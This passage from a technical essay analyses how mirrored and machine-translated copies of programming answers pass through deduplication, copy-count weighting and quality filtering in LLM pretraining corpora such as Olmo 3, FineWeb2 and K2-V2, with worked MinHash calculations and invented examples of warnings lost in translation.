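The researchers couldn't see who or what had translated a sentence, so they inferred it from the translation's quality. They used CometQE, a model that scores translations without a human version for comparison. The average score across eight translation directions, such as English to German, was 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for sentences in eight or more. Scores fell in all eight directions, for both short and long sentences. Few people would pay translators to put poor text into eight languages, so machine translation is the more likely explanation.

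Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic and found that conversation and opinion made up 22.5 percent of those that appeared in two languages and 40.1 percent of those that appeared in eight or more. The more widely translated sentences were also shorter, at about 60 characters compared with 104. When the researchers looked up 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences, most came from low-effort articles on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written first in English, and the researchers suspect that people wrote and translated them to earn advertising money.

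Computing didn't show the same increase, making up 3.7 percent of sentences in two-language groups and 3.5 percent in the largest ones. The study is therefore good evidence that low-quality English text gets translated in bulk, but only indirect evidence about sites that copy answers. Its crawls stopped four months after arosh began listing translated copies of Stack Overflow, so they can't include anything those sites added later.

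The closest thing to an update covers only South Slavic websites, a much smaller part of the web. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled these sites with nearly the same method in 2021–22 and again in 2024. They then manually checked the domains that supplied the most text and removed bad ones, including sites with machine translations, machine-written text or broken characters. In the western languages of the group, such as Slovenian and Croatian, this removed 1 percent of the texts from the first crawl and 15 percent from the second. These figures combine all types of bad domain, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from translation. The researchers think it probably happened because text generators have become easier to get.

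### Why deduplication misses translations

MinHash finds copies by comparing short sequences of words, and a French translation shares hardly any with its English original apart from names and code. Developers may not compare pages across languages at all. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built FineWeb2, a corpus of 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, and ran MinHash separately within each language. English pages went into an earlier corpus, FineWeb. If a mirror network translated the certificate answer into 15 languages, deduplication could therefore leave 16 copies, the English original and 15 translations. FineWeb2 also repeats some pages that had many copies, which could raise the number further.

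Two translations into the *same* language can both survive as well. FineWeb2's settings give each document 14 sets of eight fingerprint values, and two documents match if all eight values agree in at least one set. Let s be the number of five-word sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that appear in either. The chance of a match is then

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

Suppose two mirrors use different translation programs, and their French versions of an answer differ in every tenth word. Each changed word alters the five sequences that contain it, so only half of the sequences in each version also appear in the other. So s is 1/3, and the chance of a match is about 0.2 percent. Two English mirrors that copied the answer word for word might have an s of 0.9, and MinHash would match them almost every time.

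A developer could also treat a sentence's presence in many languages as a warning sign, as Thompson and colleagues suggest. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, told them that simple rules for filtering out common translation plug-ins removed most of the sentence pairs ParaCrawl had scraped in smaller languages. These plug-ins leave traces in a page's HTML, so a developer would have to look for them before extracting the text. Identical code could also link an answer to its translations, but a common line like the certificate fix would link many unrelated pages too.

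Machine translation is hard to detect from the text alone. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether three language models from 2025 could tell human translations from machine ones. On English versions of European Union legal texts, GPT-5 correctly identified 74 percent of the human translations but only 20 percent of the machine ones. A filter with those rates would miss most of the machine text and discard about a quarter of the human text.

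The researchers also trained small classifiers to detect machine translation. These did well on legal texts from translation programs in their training data, but missed more machine translations when the program or subject was new. Detection was usually easier with longer passages, and the language models spotted poor translations more easily than good ones. Mirrors from 2019 probably used weaker translation programs than today's, so their pages may be easier to catch than newer ones. The researchers did not test programming advice, and newer language models may do better than those in the study.

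### How a translation can change the advice

In an invented example, someone asks how to clear old log files. Another user recommends `rm *.log`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".log", and adds, "Run this on nothing but a test server." A translation program puts a space after the asterisk and mistranslates "nothing but" as "not". The translated copy contains `rm * .log`, which deletes nearly every file in the folder, and a warning not to run it on a test server.

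The warning in the certificate example was a comment, so a mirror could lose it by leaving comments out. This warning is part of the answer, so the mirror copies it, but the translation reverses its meaning. Keeping the votes wouldn't help. If the English answer had a score of 50 and the mirror displayed that score, readers would see strong approval for a command that nobody had voted on.

Some translation errors are less dangerous because people notice them. If translation software changes `False` to `Falso` in a line of Python, the code fails and the reader looks for another answer. No one knows how often translation reverses a warning or damages a command on answer mirrors. CometQE scores can't show this, because a lost "not" may barely change a page's average quality.

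### Translations that made good training data

Translation doesn't have to spoil training data. For *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues deliberately translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into nine languages. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for their educational value. They used a small program that translates one sentence at a time, partly to find out whether rough translations were good enough. The resulting dataset, TransWebEdu, contains 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals.

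They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. On tests of understanding and reasoning in the nine languages, the model averaged 43.8 percent. Google's Gemma scored the same with twice as many parameters, while Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, closer in size, scored 40.4 and 42.3 percent. In Swahili and Welsh, the new model beat every other model in the comparison. These results may slightly overstate the model's ability because, as Penedo and colleagues point out, many non-English tests are themselves machine-translated.

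The model did worse where natural language and local knowledge mattered. It scored the lowest of all the models tested on French grammar and vocabulary, at 65 percent, and on an Indonesian test of local culture that native speakers had written. Wang and colleagues then continued its training on 90 billion tokens, about half of them ordinary web text. Its French score rose to 75 percent and its Indonesian score from 49 to 58 percent.

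I think TransWebEdu differs from the translated pages that worried Thompson and colleagues mostly because of its source. It began with selected educational pages, while Thompson and colleagues found mass translations of articles that took little effort to write. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a matching model on translations of unselected pages, so they can't show how much the selection contributed.

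Translation quality seems to have mattered less, at least on these tests. Wang and colleagues retranslated some of the same text with Mistral 7B, a language model that could work on longer passages. A model trained on those translations averaged 47.2 percent across four languages, against 46.7 percent for one trained on the sentence-by-sentence versions. The small difference is only weak evidence that advice survives poor translation, since a model can do well on general reasoning tests and still have learned a command with a misplaced space.

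Another difference is that Wang and colleagues knew which documents in TransWebEdu were translations, because they had made the translations themselves. This helps the developer more than the model, since the training text had an end marker between documents but nothing to show which ones were translations. If the developers found a dangerous error on an English page, they could remove that page and all nine translations. Someone who collects mirror pages from a crawl would first have to discover that they belong together.

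### Reddit's translations of its own threads

Reddit, a large discussion site where users vote on posts and comments, translates its own pages, starting with French. Slator, a news site about the translation industry, quoted Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, on plans to translate the company's "entire corpus" with language models. In September 2024, Reddit (2024) announced that it was extending translation to more than 35 other countries. It said that translated posts would have a banner and a way to show the original, and that the translations would also appear in search results.

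A translated Reddit thread keeps its usual address, with a language code added at the end, such as "tl=fr" for French. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, described the system in GSQi's *Reddit AI translations have scaled across languages and Google rankings are booming* (2025) and found threads in as many as 22 languages. A year later, in *Global Growth Gone Wild*, he found pages with 31 language or country versions and counted 4.7 million translated pages in Google's German results.

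Google had penalized other sites for mass translation like Reddit's, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ranking Reddit AI Translated Pages Too Well* (2025) argued that Reddit's pages could easily break the same rules. According to Schwartz's *Reddit uses AI to translate millions of pages*, Google replied that AI translation isn't automatically spam.

These pages also reached people through AI search. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Translated Reddit Is Winning AI Citations*, counted 64.8 million links to Reddit in AI-written answers from March to early June 2026, using data from Peec AI, a company that tracks such links. About 3.7 million led to translated pages. In Germany, translated pages made up 52 percent of the Reddit links in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. ChatGPT had largely stopped linking to translated pages by June. GSQi's *Reddit’s AI Translations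 Finally Drop Heavily In Google And AI Search* (2026) reported that they also fell steeply in Google's results after a core update in May and a spam update in June.

Reddit translates comments along with posts, so an objection stays with the advice it concerns. Reddit didn't mention votes in its announcement, but the translated page is the same thread at a slightly longer address, so the scores probably stay too. Scores may be a more dependable warning than comments, since a translation program can garble a comment but should leave a score of minus three unchanged. A reader who doubts the translation can open the original thread, whereas many answer mirrors don't link to the pages they copied.

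Open corpora may contain few machine-translated Reddit pages. Reddit's public robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit, disallows all crawling, and Common Crawl follows such files. Reddit gives Google a different version that allows it to crawl the site. If some translated pages did get into a corpus, a developer could remove them with one rule that filters out Reddit addresses containing "tl=".

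## What deduplication does with copied answers: the Olmo 3 corpus

Translated mirrors get past deduplication because they share so few words with the original. An English mirror repeats the original almost word for word, so deduplication ought to remove most of those copies. Olmo 3 is a good corpus for checking this, because its developers published the settings and the results of each stage:

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
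|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | Nothing | 38.7 billion |
| Exact copies | Documents with identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near copies | Documents with nearly the same text | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Passages of 500 bytes or more that occur more than once | 9.7 billion |

Nobody has counted the mirrors at each stage, but the settings are enough to work out roughly what would happen to one.

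Developers deduplicate to save computing time and to stop models from reciting their training data. Lee and colleagues (2022) showed that removing repeated passages helps with both. Deduplication does not check whether a text is true, so it would remove 19 of 20 copies of the official advice on certificate errors as readily as 19 of 20 copies of the bad answer. Cutting the bad answer to one copy would still help, because the model would see it less often. The benefit depends on how many copies deduplication actually removes and whether the remaining one includes the warning.

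### Identical copies

Ettinger and colleagues gave each document a hash, a number that a program calculates from the text. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing one character produces a completely different one. The team compared hashes within each of the 104 crawls and then across all of them. The first comparison removed 24 percent of the documents and the second removed another 43 percent.

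Many of these were probably unchanged pages that Common Crawl had visited more than once. A mirror page that copies an answer perfectly but adds its own site name has a different hash, so this step keeps it unless the text extractor has already removed everything the mirror added. The team kept one arbitrary copy of each text, so an answer from Stack Overflow could stay in the corpus under a mirror's web address. This doesn't change the wording the model learns from, but it would mislead anyone who later tried to find the source.

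One mirror page can also pass this stage several times if its adverts or list of related questions change between crawls. If Common Crawl visited each of 20 mirrors five times and found slightly different text each time, 100 documents would go on to the next stage.

### How MinHash finds near copies

Ettinger and colleagues aimed the second stage at documents that appear on several sites and differ only in their headers or footers, as many copied answer pages do.

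The program splits each document into overlapping five-token sequences. As with the translated copies, s is the Jaccard similarity of two documents, the share of their combined sequences that appear in both.

Calculating s for every pair would take far too long, since 12.7 billion documents make about 80 billion billion pairs, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Across any two documents, every sequence is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two recorded numbers match only if the sequence with the smallest number is in both documents, and the chance of that is s.

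The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r numbers each. All the numbers in one band agree with probability s^r. If at least one band agrees completely, the program treats the documents as possible copies. The probability of this is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

A larger r makes the test stricter, and a larger b makes it more lenient. FineWeb, like FineWeb2, uses 14 bands of eight, as does *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which looks for near copies across several multilingual corpora at once. Ettinger and colleagues used FineWeb's settings for academic PDFs but chose 26 bands of 11 for web pages. The formula gives these chances of a match:

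| Similarity, s | FineWeb's settings | Olmo 3's web settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Olmo 3's settings are a little stricter, and the team added a second check. In groups of fewer than 500 possible copies, it calculated the actual similarity of every pair, this time using three-token sequences. It ran larger groups through MinHash again with 200 bands of 31. At those settings, two documents with an s of 0.8 have only an 18 percent chance of matching, so copies of a very widely copied text have to be more alike before any are removed.

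### What makes a mirror look different

Suppose the question and answers on a page contain 500 five-token sequences. A mirror copies them all and adds a header and adverts that contain another 100. Then s is 500/600, or 0.83, and the two pages have a 98 percent chance of matching.

Now suppose the original also has comments with 150 sequences, which the mirror leaves out. The similarity falls to 500/750, or 0.67. MinHash would flag this pair only about a quarter of the time, and even then the second check would probably reject the match, because the team was aiming for a similarity of 0.8. The mirrors would still match one another because they all lack the comments. The original would then stay in the corpus with its comments, along with at least one mirror.

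The certificate answer has only one short comment, so dropping that comment would barely change s on a page this long. The original and its mirrors would probably end up in the same group, and the warning would be kept only if the original was.

Changing the order of the answers makes little difference to s. The only new sequences are those that span the end of one answer and the start of the next, with at most four at each join. Reordering five answers changes up to 20 of the 500 sequences, so s is still at least 480/520, or about 0.92. The program would treat a mirror that lists answers by date as a copy of a page that lists them by votes. If it keeps the mirror's version, the corpus loses the order that readers' votes produced.

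A mirror with one answer per page is much harder to catch. If the answer accounts for 100 of the original's 500 sequences, s is at most 0.2, even though every word is copied. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, used a separate test for such partial copies and found that 180 of 2,944 sampled documents, about 6 percent, were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus even after MinHash. Old Polish newspapers differ from answer mirrors, but MinHash can miss partial copies in both.

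Very short copies are also hard to match. If two mirrors share a question and a one-line fix that together contain 60 sequences, and each mirror adds 40 of its own, s is 60/140, or 0.43. The chance of a match is then about 0.2 percent. The earlier length rules would remove many pages this short, but MinHash would hardly ever match the rest.

### Which copy stays

When several documents match, Ettinger and colleagues keep the one with the latest crawl date. This makes sense for a single page that changes over time, because the newest version has the most recent edits and comments. It works less well across sites. If Common Crawl last visited Stack Overflow's page in June and a mirror in September, they keep the mirror. With 20 mirrors and the last visits in random order, they would keep the original only one time in 21.

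The dates can also be misleading. If a page stayed the same for ten years, the first stage kept an arbitrary crawl of it. If that was the oldest crawl, a mirror from five years ago would appear newer than the original, even if the original is still online.

The group of duplicates may not include the original page. Olmo 3's URL filter uses blocklists from RefinedWeb, which excluded stackoverflow.com from its data. Olmo 3's pretraining data has no separate Stack Exchange collection. If Olmo 3's filter also blocked the site, deduplication could only keep a copy from a mirror.

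*K2-V2* (2025), an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a better rule for choosing which copy to keep. Its corpus combines 99 Common Crawl snapshots with curated sources, including Stack Exchange's own data. The developers rebuilt whole discussions from that data, with the questions, answers, comments and code together, then looked for near copies across the whole corpus. When a curated document matched a crawled page, they kept the curated one. When both documents were of the same kind, they preferred the newer one. For the certificate answer, this rule would keep the discussion with the warning and remove any mirror that matched it.

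But the rule seems to have applied to little of the Stack Exchange text. *K2-V2* lists how much of the training mix came from documents with and without near copies. Stack Exchange discussions without a near copy made up 0.476 percent of the mix, and those with at least one made up 0.010 percent, even though the developers used the latter twice. If each discussion is counted once, only about 1 percent of the Stack Exchange text had a near copy that the method detected.

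This is the closest any of these pipelines comes to measuring mirrors. The result could mean that the earlier filters had already removed most mirrors, or that the method failed to match mirrors that were there, which is quite likely for at least some. A full discussion with all its comments looks very different from a mirror with one answer. K2-V2 also compares sequences of 13 words instead of five tokens, so each changed word affects more sequences. A mirror with every tenth word changed shares no 13-word sequence with the original. When nothing matches, the curated discussion and the mirrors all stay in the corpus.

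Another possible rule is to keep the longest document in each group, as *Wieszcz-XIX* does. On answer pages, that would favour a version with comments, but also a mirror with many adverts.

### Copies in different shards

For the second stage, Ettinger and colleagues divided the 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards of about the same size and ran MinHash on each one separately. Two mirrors that look identical therefore both stay if they are in different shards.

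The paper gives no rule for assigning documents to shards. If the team did it at random, a group of k copies would on average leave

32 × (1 − (31/32)^k)

survivors, because each shard with at least one copy keeps one. This assumes that all the copies are close enough to match. Twenty copies would leave about 15. An answer with just two copies would keep both about 97 percent of the time. The 100 documents from repeated visits to 20 mirrors would leave about 31, so the corpus could contain more copies of the answer than there were mirrors.

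Random shards would also help the original survive. Without them, its chance of being the newest in a group with 20 mirrors is 1 in 21, about 5 percent. With 32 shards, it only has to be newer than the mirrors in its own shard, which raises its chance of surviving to about 74 percent. The training data would then probably include the warning, but also many copies of the answer without it.

Other ways of assigning documents to shards would give different results. If each shard contained pages from neighbouring crawls, copies from the same period would be compared with each other but not with older ones. If the team had sorted pages by web address, mirrors on different sites might rarely be compared, and nearly all 20 could stay. Sorting by address seems unlikely, since the team wanted to find documents copied across sites.

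Some indirect evidence suggests that deduplicating in shards left many near-identical pages in the corpus. *CuraWeb* also used MinHash on English Common Crawl pages after removing exact copies, and this cut the number of documents by 65.8 percent, compared with 23 percent in Olmo 3. The two teams filtered their pages differently beforehand, so the shards may explain only part of the gap. A researcher could test this more directly by searching Olmo 3's public data for the text of a widely mirrored answer. Finding a dozen near-identical pages would support the estimate for random shards, while finding only one would suggest that the copies had been in the same shard.

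Comparing every document with the whole corpus would avoid the problem. *FOLD* (2026) describes a system that checks each new document against all those already in the collection. In tests with 30 million documents, it found 94 to 97 percent of the near copies it was meant to find. Olmo 3's second stage had more than 400 times as many documents, so it isn't clear whether the method would work as well there.

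### Repeated passages

The third stage removes copied text from documents that are otherwise different. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists the text from every starting point in alphabetical order, which puts identical passages next to each other. Ettinger and colleagues marked every repeated passage of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words of English. Removing these passages cut the text by 14 percent but eliminated few whole documents.

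A one-line fix is much too short for this stage to catch on its own. The stage would remove it only as part of a longer identical passage, for example if the mirrors had copied the question and answer together unchanged.

The third stage can also remove a warning that appears nowhere else. To avoid leaving scraps of text behind, the team deleted everything between two repeated passages if repeated text made up at least 80 percent of the whole stretch. Suppose a Stack Overflow page has a 600-byte answer, an 80-byte comment warning against it, and then a 700-byte answer, and a mirror in the same shard has both answers without the comment. The answers make up 1,300 of the 1,380 bytes, or 94 percent, so the program could delete the comment along with them.

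This stage also ran on separate shards, and the paper's two descriptions of it differ slightly. According to the main text, there were 57 shards, and at least one copy of each repeated passage stayed in the corpus. According to the appendix, there were 56, and if a shard contained more than one copy of a passage, every copy in it was removed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what happens in the second case. If C copies land at random in N shards, the expected number left is

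C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

For the 15 copies that remained after the second stage, this gives about 12. If each shard keeps one copy instead, about 13 remain. So even if the copied passage is long enough for the third stage to catch, that stage would remove it from only about two or three of the copies the second stage left, and 12 or 13 of the original 20 would still have their full text.

Wang and colleagues at Tencent fixed this by counting passages across the entire corpus. Their program splits documents at natural breaks such as line ends, hashes each piece, and counts how often each hash occurs. In a corpus that had already been through MinHash without shards, lines that occurred more than once still made up about 46 percent of the text.

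The Olmo 3 deduplication rule deliberately leaves some repetition, keeping more copies of short or moderately common passages and fewer of long or very common ones. At the settings used, at least ten copies of a 100-character line that appears on 20 pages would remain, while a passage of 512 characters or more could be cut to one. The program keeps whichever copies come first by document number, so a mirror is as likely to be kept as the original.

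Models trained on the result did slightly better on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 52.9 percent against 51.5 percent with MinHash alone. Keeping exactly one copy of each passage gave 52.1 percent. That is a reasonable case for keeping some repetition to raise test scores. But repetition is a problem when the advice is bad, because a dangerous one-line fix is the kind of short text that would be kept in several copies.

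### Matching by meaning

None of these methods can detect an answer that a mirror has thoroughly reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its later training data for text equivalent to problems from two programming tests. Two common filters, MinHash and a search for shared 13-word sequences, would together have caught 0.09 percent of the equivalents for one test and none for the other.

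These were programming exercises, and some of the equivalents were probably written independently. Still, the result suggests that a mirror site could get past MinHash by having a language model rewrite each answer. The rewritten answers would also make the advice more convincing than exact copies would, because they would look like the work of different people.

Some newer pipelines add a step that compares meanings. A small model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar meanings. *CuraWeb* applied this step after MinHash and went from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion. The step was aimed at two kinds of page that MinHash had missed: slightly updated versions of the same page from different crawls, and pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for different American states.

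Meaning-based matching can also help developers who combine corpora. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) took about 58 percent of their pretraining mix from Olmo 3's web data, so they could have inherited any mirrors that Olmo 3 had kept. They compared embeddings across all their sources, including a Stack Exchange collection. This comparison and a check for exact copies together removed 11.6 percent of the tokens they had gathered, mostly where corpora built from Common Crawl overlapped.

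The method could catch reworded mirrors and, with an embedding model that works across languages, some translated ones. But in CuraWeb's tests, 37.5 percent of the matches in the highest similarity range were false. The developers reduced this to 28 percent by removing a document only when its similarities to several others added up to a high enough score.

False matches could be a particular problem for advice. A page that recommends switching off the certificate check and a page that explains why nobody should do that share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Their embeddings could be close enough for the program to treat them as copies and delete the one with the explanation.

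## Copy counts and quality scores used in place of votes: FineWeb2

After deduplication, a developer knows how many copies each page had. Some developers treat a high count as a sign of quality and repeat those pages in the training data. Others repeat the pages that a quality classifier scores highest. Copy counts or classifier scores, rather than readers' votes, then determine which text a model sees most often.

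### When removing more copies didn't help

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that removing more copies does not always give a better model, contrary to what they had expected. They ran MinHash on 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, starting with the newest and deleting any page in an older crawl that matched a page already processed. This removed up to 90 percent of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of this text did little better on benchmarks than one trained on text with no copies removed.

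To find out why, they trained two models on text from a single late-2013 crawl. One learned from the 10 percent of the text that deduplication had kept, and the other from the text it had removed, which they first deduplicated separately within that crawl. The removed text produced the better model. The kept pages, which matched nothing in newer crawls, had more adverts, meaningless keyword lists and bad formatting.

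The team then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better scores. In a longer report on the project, Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb, suggested that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages. Removing clusters of fewer than about 100 pages may do harm, because odd pages without copies then make up more of the corpus. Better filters might reduce this harm by removing the odd pages.

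Under FineWeb's rule, the number of copies of an answer in the corpus depends more on how long the answer stays online than on how many mirrors copy it. If Common Crawl visits the certificate answer and its twenty mirrors in 30 crawls, and MinHash matches all 21 pages each time, FineWeb keeps one random page per crawl. The corpus then has 30 copies of the answer, the same number as with a single mirror. On average, only one or two of the 30 would be the original page with its warning, and there is a 23 percent chance that none would be.

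### How rehydration works

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues removed copies across all crawls and then put some of them back. They call this "rehydration", and it works like this:

1. MinHash finds the duplicate clusters in each language. The program keeps one page from each cluster and records how many pages the cluster had.
2. Rule-based filters delete pages that look like poor text.
3. The developers work out what share of the pages the filters deleted, both for the whole language and for each cluster size.
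4. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, which means that each of its remaining pages appears ten times in the training data. Sizes with a removal rate above the language's overall rate get a weight of 1, and the rest get something in between.

If the weights in between follow a straight line, the weight for a cluster size is

w = 1 + 9 × (g − r) / (g − m),

where g is the overall removal rate, r is the rate for that size, and m is the lowest rate for any size. Suppose the filters delete 40 percent of all French pages, 25 percent of those with twenty copies, and 20 percent at the best size. The weight for twenty copies is then 7.75. If twenty mirrors carried the same French translation of the certificate answer, the model would see it about eight times.

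That number comes from how well other French pages with twenty copies did on the filters, and it has little to do with the certificate answer.

Penedo and colleagues found a U-shaped curve when they plotted the removal rates for French. The filters removed an above-average share of pages with no copies and of the most heavily copied 0.1 percent, and a smaller share of the pages in between. Most of the other languages they checked had a similar curve, though its position depended on the size of the corpus.

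The pages without copies may resemble the leftovers from the 2013 crawl. Templates are at the other extreme. *K2-V2* reports that clusters of 1,000 or more pages usually contained generic text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. A mirrored answer with twenty copies could well fall in the favoured middle range.

The main argument for rehydration is that it generally raised benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication had achieved little. Penedo and colleagues also trained models on pages from different ranges of cluster size, and the results agreed closely with the removal rates. Together, these results are decent evidence that moderately copied pages are better training text on average.

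### What fixed weights do to the certificate answer

*TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier recipe, used weights that its developers chose by hand. They combined 99 crawls with 14 other sources, removed copies from the whole collection, and then repeated pages according to how many copies they had found. Pages with 2 to 5 copies appeared three times, those with 6 to 100 five times, those with 101 to 1,000 eight times, and those with more than 1,000 ten times. The repetition turned about 5 trillion tokens into more than 15 trillion.

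TxT360 with these weights beat FineWeb on several measures, but it also contained Wikipedia, research papers and other curated text that FineWeb didn't add, so the comparison can't show how much the weights contributed. Penedo and colleagues criticised the weights for depending on the size of the corpus and for favouring the most heavily copied pages, which they had found to be worse.

With twenty mirrors, the certificate answer would appear five times if MinHash matched all the copies. The total changes if MinHash misses some matches or if Common Crawl visits the mirrors repeatedly:

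| What MinHash finds | Calculation | Times the model sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 20 | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Two clusters of 10 | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Five clusters of 4 | 5 × 3 | 15 |
| No matches | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| One cluster of 100, after five visits to each mirror | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| One cluster of 120, after six visits to each mirror | 1 × 8 | 8 |

Poor matching therefore raises the total, and even perfect matching gives the bad answer five times the exposure of a correct page that nobody copied.

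*K2-V2* used the same weights for its crawled pages when training a 70-billion-parameter model. Pages with 11 to 100 copies supplied about 10 percent of the training mix.

K2-V2's preference for curated text helps only if the full Stack Exchange discussion matches the mirrors. If it doesn't, the discussion would appear once and the mirrors' version, which lacks the warning, would appear five times.

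### The evidence that copied pages are better

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They used several methods to select 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. They tested the models on 22 tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores about 25 percent.

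| How they chose the text | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole clusters, leaving their copies in | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all copies, then pick pages at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Pick pages at random without removing copies first | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Use only pages with at least seven copies, once each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Use pages that rank high on both copy count and a classifier's score, once each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

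A random sample this small seldom includes the same text twice, but it is more likely to include a text that has many copies. It outperformed the sample without copies, which suggests that copied pages are better training data. The strong result for pages with at least seven copies suggests the same, although selecting only those pages discarded more than 96 percent of the documents.

Leaving the copies in gave the worst result. Fang and colleagues' experiments therefore support using copy counts to choose pages, but give weaker support for repeating pages when there is plenty of other text. In a separate test with only about twice as much text as they needed, taking the pages with the best classifier scores and repeating them up to five times worked slightly better than the alternatives.

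The MMLU gap between keeping and removing copies may also have more to do with the small size of the models than with the copies. With another team's deduplicated version of the corpus, the gap was about 13 points for 7-billion-parameter models but only 1.5 points for 12-billion-parameter ones. Several of the smaller models scored barely above chance.

DCLM-Baseline had already been filtered with a quality classifier, and Fang and colleagues found that such filtering favours pages with copies. The shares published in *K2-V2* are consistent with this. Its developers used another model to select about 22 percent of their crawled pages as especially good. Without the repetition weights, about half of the text in that group came from pages with copies, compared with about a quarter of the remaining text. Copy counts and classifier scores are therefore not independent measures of a page's quality.

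The Olmo 3 team cites Fang and colleagues for the view that a high copy count is some evidence of quality, though weak. The team still removed copies aggressively, which discarded that evidence, and used classifier scores to decide what to repeat.

### What twenty mirrors can show

These experiments compare pages from across the web. They don't show that the more widely copied of two Stack Overflow answers is more likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is sound, once we know it has twenty copies, are

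odds(sound) × P(20 copies | sound) / P(20 copies | unsound).

For a page picked from the whole web, the last fraction may well be above 1, since useful pages probably attract more copies than gibberish. But a mirror that republishes most of Stack Overflow copies sound and dangerous answers alike, so the fraction is close to 1 and the twenty copies are almost no evidence that the answer is sound. The mirrors' owners judged Stack Overflow as a source of visitors without judging the certificate answer. Rehydration would boost an answer with a score of minus three as much as one with a score of 50.

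Some mirrors may leave out answers with negative scores, which would make their copies slightly informative. Nobody appears to have checked how many do.

A defender of copy counts can reply that most copies don't come from mirrors. Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so a high count often means that one page has stayed online for years. An experiment on FineWeb supports this reply. After deduplicating each crawl separately, Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one page per web address, which removed 71.5 percent of the tokens.

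*K2-V2* similarly argues that copy count is only an indirect sign of quality, while the number of years a page persists is a simple and effective one. Its smaller clusters were typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list kept up to date.

Staying online for years is probably better evidence of a page's quality than being mirrored, because somebody has to keep paying for the site and may also correct it. It is still weak evidence that a particular answer is right, since a bad answer can stay on Stack Overflow until somebody deletes it, and a mirror can stay online as long as its adverts pay for the hosting.

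A developer can partly separate repeat crawls of the same page from copies on mirror sites. The dataset card for LLM360's *TxT360* describes records of both the total number of copies and the number of crawls they came from. Its example page has 166 copies from 57 crawls, or about three per crawl. A single page that Common Crawl visits once per crawl would have one copy per crawl, while twenty mirrors visited in each of five crawls would have 100 copies, or 20 per crawl. Weighting pages by the number of crawls instead of copies would greatly reduce the mirrors' weight, although some records don't say which crawls the copies came from.

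### Agreement between corpora

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* counts how many corpora contain a page, which is easy to confuse with the number of copies. Alrashed and Orabona combined existing corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and kept only pages that appeared in at least two of them. Under this rule, twenty mirrors within one corpus count as one source, and a single mirror page that passed the filters of four corpora counts as four.

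The reasoning is that each team used its own filters, so a bad page missed by one team would probably be caught by another. On Arabic benchmarks, a model trained on the matching pages scored 0.161, against 0.154 for the best single corpus, ArabicWeb24. In Turkish, a model trained on the matching pages improved on FineWeb2 by 5.5 percent.

Relying on agreement alone is risky because a page can be good even if only one team keeps it. About 94 percent of the documents in ArabicWeb24 survived deduplication against the other corpora, so few had matches elsewhere, yet it was the strongest Arabic corpus on its own.

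The teams' decisions also aren't fully independent. They draw heavily on the same pool of web pages, and one of the corpora, CulturaX, is partly built from another, the multilingual version of C4. If both contain the same mirror page, the second "vote" may be just another copy. Even when the teams agree independently, they mostly agree about how a page is written.

### What quality classifiers reward

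The good examples for Olmo 3's classifier are chat transcripts and answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Most consist of a question or request followed by a helpful reply, and answer mirrors have the same format.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of page such classifiers tend to select. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, including tutorials, comment sections and question-and-answer forums. They then applied the educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu and a second quality filter, DCLM-fasttext, which is closely related to Olmo 3's classifier.

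Both filters increased the share of question-and-answer forums in the corpus, though by different amounts. They also favoured tutorials, academic writing and explanatory articles. A mirrored answer's format therefore probably helps it pass these filters.

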